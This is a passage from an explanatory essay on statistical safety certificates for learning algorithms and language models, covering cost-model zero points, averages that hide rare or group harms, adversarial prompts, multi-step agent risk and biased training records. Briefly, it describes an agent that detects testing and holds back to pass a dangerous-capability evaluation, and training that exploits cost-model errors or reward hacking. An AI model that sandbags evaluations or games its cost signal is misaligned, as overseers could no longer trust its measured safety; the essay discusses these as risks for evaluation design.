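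Something else therefore has to set the zero point. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) builds a scale of harms from 231 comparisons and makes the scores add up to zero, so zero is the average harm on the list. In their later rounds, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on squared costs, which pulls the average cost in the comparison data toward zero. If HC-RLHF kept this penalty, a cost of zero means roughly "as harmful as the average response in the comparison data". Without it, the zero point depends on arbitrary details of training, such as the cost model's initial weights.

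Such a zero can be a very weak standard. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a cost model from comparisons alone and found that their starting model already had an average cost of about zero. Only 55% of its responses were safe, if safe means a cost of zero or less. A threshold of τ = 0 would have required almost no improvement. The 30 trials of HC-RLHF used a different language model, so its starting cost may have been different, but the threshold of zero has the same problem.

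One solution is to constrain the new model's score relative to the starting model's, as the insulin constraint did with the old dosing policy, so that the unknown constant cancels out. This helps only if the starting model is an acceptable standard. Another solution is to use human safety labels, as in Safe RLHF. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likewise advises converting Bradley–Terry scores into calibrated probabilities before using them for safety decisions.

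### An average, scored by the model used in training

Even when a cost of zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones, a low average cost doesn't mean that most responses are safe. If 60% of responses have a cost of 1 and 40% have a cost of −4, the average is −1, although most responses are unsafe.

Costs also don't measure how severe a harm is. A large difference in cost between two responses means that people almost always judge the same one to be worse. They might do so whether that response contains a cruel insult or working instructions for a weapon. Rare but catastrophic responses therefore may not raise the average cost much, and when the sample contains none, the t-test has the weakness described earlier.

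*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* compares the model's whole distribution of costs, not just the average, with the starting model's. Its method, RAD, sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and adds up the reductions at each rank, optionally giving more weight to the worst responses. One version with this weighting raised the share of responses scored safe to 97%, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. But the sum ignores ranks where costs increase, so a model could meet the target by improving its ordinary responses while its worst ones get worse. The claimed reduction in risk holds only if no such increases remain. RAD also lacks the safety test that HC-RLHF runs after training.

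The larger problem is that the cost model makes errors. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, cost models agreed with the human safety labels about 85% to 96% of the time and predicted people's comparisons about 75% of the time. They may be less accurate on the responses of a finished language model, because training searches for responses with low costs and can find harmful ones that the cost model wrongly scores as harmless. A safety test on new prompts doesn't reveal these errors if the same cost model scores the responses.

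A better test would have people label the candidate's responses to the safety prompts. It would limit the share of harmful responses, so it would need neither a cost threshold nor a t-test. With 4,000 labeled responses and δ = 0.05, a model would pass a 5% limit under the exact binomial bound if up to 177 responses, or 4.4%, were labeled harmful. With 400, it would pass with up to 12, or 3%. The labels would still contain mistakes, and Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety only about two-thirds of the time, but the language model wouldn't have been trained to satisfy these labelers.

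### When users look for the worst prompt

HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that the distribution of prompts stays the same after training. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase requests to evade detection.

Suppose responses to ordinary prompts have an average cost of −5, while responses to one kind of attack have an average cost of 20. If these attacks make up 1% of the safety prompts, the overall average is −4.75. But the average is 20 for a user who sends only these attacks, and a certificate for the overall average offers no protection against them. Reweighting the safety data, as in Shifty, can't help if the data doesn't include the attack.

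One alternative is to certify each prompt separately. A language model can give a different response each time, so even one prompt has a harm rate. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, estimate this rate by generating many responses and computing exact binomial bounds. In their example, they found no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0, where the model's word choices are more random. A certificate therefore applies only to the settings used in the test. Their new method searches for harmful responses and gives lower bounds on the harm rate, so it can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

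A low harm rate on one prompt may also be too high if a user can submit the prompt repeatedly. If 1,000 sampled responses are all harmless, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a user who submits the prompt 231 times has an even chance of getting at least one harmful response.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies a language model together with guardrails that screen its output. It gives an upper bound on the combined system's risk that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It can also approve a set of guardrail settings while correcting for the number of tests, much as Learn then Test does. The combined system is closer to what a company deploys than a bare language model is, but a bound from sampled prompts still doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

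### When one task takes many steps

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Safe RLHF covers only single responses, not longer conversations. An agent that writes code or manages files may take hundreds of steps in one task. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, a task with 1,000 steps causes harm 63% of the time.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) studies how to combine guarantees for single steps into one for the whole task. The sum of the steps' risks is always a valid upper bound on the total risk. When errors at different steps tend to occur in the same tasks, the true risk is lower than the sum, and with enough test data the paper's bound was 13.7% tighter than the sum. But on a different data set, the guarantee for one step failed every time.

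According to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), each step of an agent's task depends on earlier steps, which violates the independence that standard bounds require. So 1,000 steps of one task cannot count as 1,000 safety cases. The test can instead count each whole task as one case, as long as the tasks are independent of one another. By the earlier rule, certifying a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 tasks then takes about 3,000 complete tasks with no harm. The paper also notes that the probabilities must be re-estimated whenever the underlying language model changes, so each update would need another test.

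Whether an agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt can matter as much as its success rate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four milestones. An evaluator starts the agent just before each milestone ten times, and the agent fails all 40 times. These results give 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task stays below 1% over at least 169 attempts in use if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but over only 10 if it keeps its progress.

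This result assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in use than in the evaluation, which the evaluation can't check. An agent that recognized it was being tested and held back would violate this assumption, but its evaluation record would look just as clean as if the assumption held.

Certifying a filter around the agent avoids some of these problems. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a filter that blocks actions when the risk of irreversible harm, such as deleting a database, becomes too high. Engineers describe the agent's situation with a few true-or-false properties, and the method uses past records to estimate how actions change them. At a chosen confidence level, the resulting limit on harm within one task holds for any agent that acts through the filter, so replacing the language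 model doesn't by itself invalidate the certificate. The researchers tried one filter with a scripted agent and three language models. The properties the engineers choose must capture everything that affects the risk.

We have not checked whether any AI company's 2026 safety documents contain a high-confidence certificate of this kind. A certificate would have to define the harm and how it is judged, describe the prompts or tasks it covers, and state an upper bound on the harm rate with its δ. A low harm rate on a benchmark would not be enough.

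## Does certifying a constraint only move the difficulty into writing it?

A certificate for a language model can be statistically correct and still useless, if it rests on a poor definition of harm. The same is true of the hospital's certificate. A skeptic could turn this into a general argument:

1. The certificate covers only g.
2. The data must be able to measure g, so g is a stand-in for the harm that people care about.
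3. The algorithm may do anything that g doesn't forbid.
4. Good behavior therefore depends on whoever writes g, and writing a good g may be as hard as the original problem.

The framework's inventors accept that the certificate covers only g. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues wrote that their framework does not address "imbuing intelligent machines with a notion of morality or human-like values", nor "the problem of avoiding undesirable behavior that the user never considered". They wanted to help users who know what they want to prevent but have no effective way to tell the algorithm. On the project's website, UMass Amherst describes the aim as making algorithms "obedient", which means the results still depend on the quality of the instructions.

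For behavior the user never considered, they refer readers to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues, 2016), which lists five research problems about accidents. Two of them come from having the wrong objective: harmful side effects, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers didn't intend. Both can still occur when a constraint has a gap.

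But the skeptic's conclusion goes too far. In the hiring example, a manager using a penalty had to decide what gap between the groups was unacceptable and then find the weight λ that would enforce that decision. A Seldonian algorithm removes the need to find λ. The manager has to define the gap either way, so certification doesn't create that difficulty. However, it can create misplaced confidence, because people may examine a model less closely if it comes with a guarantee.

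### Harms that the constraint leaves out

Within the limits set by the constraint g, the algorithm's behavior depends on the objective f. In the insulin study, the constraint covered only low blood sugar, and the new policies made high blood sugar more common. Thomas and colleagues call this undesirable but "not the behavior that we instructed the Seldonian algorithm to avoid".

The comparison algorithm, which had no constraint, also made high blood sugar more common, so the limit on low blood sugar can't be the whole explanation. The objective weighted low levels twice as heavily as high ones, which also favored reducing lows even if highs became more common. It still penalized high levels, which probably helped keep the increase small. In the researchers' plots, the time spent at or above 180 changes by only a few percent of its original level.

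Nothing would limit a harm that is missing from both f and g. In the simulations, low blood sugar almost disappears when the setting CR is very large, because the patient injects very little insulin. At CR = 50, the patient would take 1.2 units for a 60-gram meal instead of 6. This policy would satisfy a constraint on low blood sugar alone, and it would score well on an objective that ignored high blood sugar.

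Thomas and colleagues add that the usual clinical measures, such as the share of time with high blood sugar, reflect the quality of the constraint, objective and starting policy that the researchers chose, rather than the algorithm's success. This divides the credit and blame fairly, but a patient's health depends on both the algorithm and those choices.

Limiting one harm can make another worse. Suppose a hospital rewards a model for freeing up to 30 beds a day, and the model can discharge patients early or move them out of intensive care early. Without a constraint, it frees 20 beds through discharges and 10 through transfers. The hospital then limits harmful discharges, which leaves room for only 12 early discharges. The model can still free 30 beds by transferring 18 patients. If every transfer is equally risky, the harm from transfers, which the hospital didn't limit, grows by 80%.

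This happens because discharges and transfers both free beds, so one can replace the other. If the hospital had no target and the value of a discharge didn't depend on the number of transfers, limiting discharges would leave transfers unchanged. Limiting one harm can even reduce a harm the constraint omits if both have the same cause, such as a model that underestimates how sick patients are.

A harm left out of the constraint can still fall. Thomas and colleagues reran the insulin simulations with a worse starting policy, which drew CR values between 20 and 30 and CF values between 5 and 10. The algorithm then reduced both low and high blood sugar, although it constrained only low blood sugar. In the original study, the starting policy was closer to the best available settings, and reducing one problem increased the other. An omitted harm is therefore most likely to grow once a good search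 has used up the easy improvements.

A limit can also allow more of the harm it covers. If the hospital's doctors wrongly send home 2% of patients, a limit of 5% lets the algorithm return a model that harms more people than the doctors do. The algorithm will search for such a model if the extra harm improves f. With 1,000 safety cases, a model is likely to pass only if its harm rate is about 3.2% or less, but with 10,000 cases, 4.4% is low enough. More data can therefore lead to a more harmful model that is still within the limit. The hospital can prevent this by requiring the model to do no worse than its doctors.

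### What an average can hide

Suppose 4% of the hospital's patients don't speak its doctors' language. The model makes harmful decisions for half of them and for 1% of everyone else. Its overall harm rate is just under 3%, so with 1,000 safety cases it passes the exact binomial test about 94% of the time.

An overall harm limit of 5% allows a harm rate of up to 5%/s in a group that makes up a share s of all patients, if the model harms nobody else. If the group makes up 5% of patients or less, the model could harm every member and still meet the limit.

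The hospital can set a separate limit for each group it thinks of, but this takes a lot of data. Two sexes, five age bands and four languages make 40 groups. Suppose the model has a 3% harm rate in all of them. The hospital would need about 1,750 safety cases per group, or 70,000 in total, for the model to have a 90% chance of passing all 40 tests, compared with 830 for a single overall limit. Even then, the harm could fall on people who have something else in common, such as living alone.

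In the insulin study, Thomas and colleagues avoid averaging across people. Researchers usually judge an insulin calculator by its average results across many people, so one that is better for the population can be worse for a particular patient. Their algorithm gives a guarantee for one person, based on that person's own data, but it still averages over days and minutes.

The choice of what to average can reverse the result. One of the study's alternative constraints counted the minutes at or below 70 and ignored how low the level was. Suppose a new policy replaces 20 minutes a day at 68 with 10 minutes at 40, a dangerous level, and 10 minutes at the target of 108. The time at or below 70 falls by half, but the study's original measure, which squares the distance below 108, rises by about 45%. With enough data, the policy would pass the test that counts minutes and fail the one that squares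 the distance.

### When the records are biased

A constraint can also address the right harm but rely on records that measure it badly. The World Economic Forum's *Do big data algorithms discriminate?* (2015) describes a program that the Chicago police began using in 2010 to decide where to look for criminals, based on where people had been arrested before. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on where people commit crimes, but Brett Goldstein, the former police officer who deployed the program, said it had "absolutely nothing to do with race".

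Suppose 10% of residents in each of two neighborhoods commit a crime in a year. The police arrest 30% of the offenders in the heavily patrolled neighborhood and 15% in the other, so the arrest rates are 3% and 1.5%. A model that predicts these rates exactly has an average error of zero in both places. Given enough data, it would satisfy any limit on the gap in average errors while rating the heavily patrolled neighborhood as twice as dangerous. If the police send more patrols there, they will make more arrests, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction.

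Health care has a similar problem. According to the encyclopedia article *Algorithmic bias*, an algorithm that directed extra help to patients with complex needs was biased because Black patients had lower costs than equally unhealthy white patients. A model that predicted costs equally well for both groups could satisfy a constraint on prediction errors and still give Black patients too little help.

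In the 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues mention the same danger for the hiring example. If the records overstate the aptitude of group A, the trained model will tend to favor group A too. A safety test doesn't correct this, because it compares predictions with the same records. Suppose managers overrated group A by half a point. A model whose measured gap is within 0.1 would then favor group A by 0.4 to 0.6 points relative to true aptitude. A stricter limit would make the model reproduce the managers' bias more exactly.

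More safety data wouldn't reveal the problem either, since every record has the same fault. The hospital would need a second source of information, such as phone calls to a random sample of discharged patients, to estimate what fraction of harmful discharges reach its records. If it can show that at least 40% do, it can limit recorded harms to 2% instead of 5%. That 40% is an estimate, so it needs its own confidence bound and a share of δ.

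Some constraints don't use recorded outcomes. RobinHood's constraint on the criminal recidivism data compared how often the policy took an action for each racial group, so biased arrest records couldn't distort the safety test, though they could still distort the objective. A policy with equal rates would also satisfy such a constraint even if it made far more mistakes with one group.

### Should a certificate use the word "fair"?

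In the reviews that NeurIPS published, one referee wrote that the RobinHood paper "leans too much on fairness wording". The referee thought its real contribution was to ensure that a model has certain statistical properties and to give developers tools for checking them. Whether a model is fair also depends on how people built it and where they use it.

The referee also questioned the tutoring constraint, which compared each gender's expected score under the new policy with that gender's past average. Those past averages could reflect structural problems. Suppose men had averaged 8 out of 10 and women 5, because women had mostly received the misleading tutorial. A policy that left both averages unchanged would satisfy the constraint, and the algorithm could return it as "fair".

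The other two referees defended the approach. One counted user-defined constraints among the paper's strengths and welcomed an algorithm that can return "I don't know". The other liked the idea of certifying fairness on held-out data and asking for more data when the test fails. These are good reasons to value the method, but they don't address the objection to the word, and the published paper kept "fairness guarantees" in its title.

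The objection seems right, but it is easy to address. A developer can name the statistic, as in "the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a policy that lowers women's average score". This is more informative than "fair", and a reader can see what it leaves out. Thomas and colleagues are careful about this in places, as when they say that their measure of discrimination in the hiring example does not capture every kind of discrimination.

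Other descriptions claim more. UMass Amherst's website says that in the grades experiment, Seldonian algorithms "automatically identify and remedy the causes of unfair behavior". The algorithm searched for a model with a small gap in average errors, but it didn't find out why women earned better grades than their exam scores suggested. Stanford News (2019) wrote that the technique translates a "fuzzy goal", such as avoiding gender bias, into precise mathematical criteria. But the user does most of that translation by choosing a formula, which is the step the referee disputed.

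### Recognizing harm instead of defining it

Defenders can reply that users don't need a complete theory of good behavior. According to the UMass Amherst tutorial, a user can look through past outcomes and label the bad ones. A doctor can recognize a day with dangerously low blood sugar without knowing which settings caused it. Labeling bad outcomes is much easier than writing an objective that ranks every possible outcome.

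Labeling works best for harms that are visible in a single record. A single rejected application doesn't show that a hiring model underrates women. Someone has to suspect a problem and then compare averages. A label may also come too early, since years of slightly high blood sugar can do damage that no single day's record shows.

Labeling can also take a lot of work. To certify a harm rate below 1 in 1,000, people would have to label at least about 3,000 records. Steinhardt and colleagues treat objectives that are impractical to evaluate often as a separate research problem. The usual shortcut is to train a model to do the labeling, which brings back the errors of learned cost models. Researchers at UMass Amherst hope for interfaces that let users define bad behavior in conversation or through demonstrations. Such an interface would have to infer a definition from what the user said or showed,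 and the certificate would cover that definition even if it differed from what the user meant.

### Who should write the constraint?

Another reply is that the people who understand a harm should define it. The Los Angeles Times' *Even computer algorithms can be biased* (2019) described the framework's main attraction as letting users tell an algorithm which pitfalls to avoid without knowing much about statistics. For example, doctors know that low blood sugar is generally more dangerous than high blood sugar, which a programmer might not know.

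Expertise doesn't settle every choice, though. Thomas and colleagues ask whether doctors should accept a slight increase in mildly low blood sugar in return for a significant reduction in high blood sugar. If so, someone has to put numbers on "slight", "mildly" and "significant". Two good doctors could choose different numbers, and the algorithm would enforce either choice equally well.

The expert who writes the constraint may also have an interest in the result. A hospital that writes its own can choose one that its model will easily pass. A regulator could write it instead, and NIST, the US standards agency, has planned formal guidance and standards on AI bias. Its plans cover social factors, such as how institutions use a system, as well as computational ones. Many of the social factors would be hard to express as a constraint function g.

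A regulator's priorities can also change with the government. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Defend the Scientific Consensus on Bias and Discrimination in AI* describes an open letter from more than 200 researchers who asked governments for guardrails against AI bias. They published it while the Trump administration was rolling back protections against discrimination. If the law stops requiring a constraint, a company can drop it, and the algorithm will certify models without testing for it.

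### Adding constraints as people find new harms

Users don't have to get every constraint right the first time. They can add one without tightening the others, because a candidate solution must pass every test. When Thomas and colleagues limited high blood sugar instead of low blood sugar in the insulin study, the algorithm never found an acceptable policy, which exposed a conflict that wasn't apparent under the original constraint.

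But this approach relies on someone noticing the harm, and in a real hospital, patients may already have suffered it by then. If the hospital discovers the harm while studying its safety data, it also needs fresh data to certify a new model. And nobody can know when the list of constraints is complete.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the need for a list by penalizing side effects in general. One method, relative reachability, penalizes an agent for making situations harder to reach, as when it breaks something it can't repair. Another, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Such effects could become part of g if someone could measure them from a hospital's records, but that is still a long way off. *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, a post from an AI Safety Camp project, says that after months of discussion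 its authors were confused about how to use these methods outside simple grid worlds.

### Arguing about g in public

An explicit constraint also gives critics something specific to dispute. The NeurIPS referee could question RobinHood's tutoring constraint because the paper stated it. Few outsiders could say whether a published penalty weight of λ = 4.9 is too low, but many more could form an opinion about a 10-point gap between men and women.

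For this to work, the developer has to publish the constraint, the limit and the source of the data. The people affected also need enough time, knowledge and influence to challenge those choices. Even a well-informed debate may not end in agreement, because several common definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once, and mathematics can't determine which to use. Still, a hospital that published its constraint would have to explain why it accepts harm in 5% of cases, and why it set no separate limit for patients who don't speak its doctors' language.
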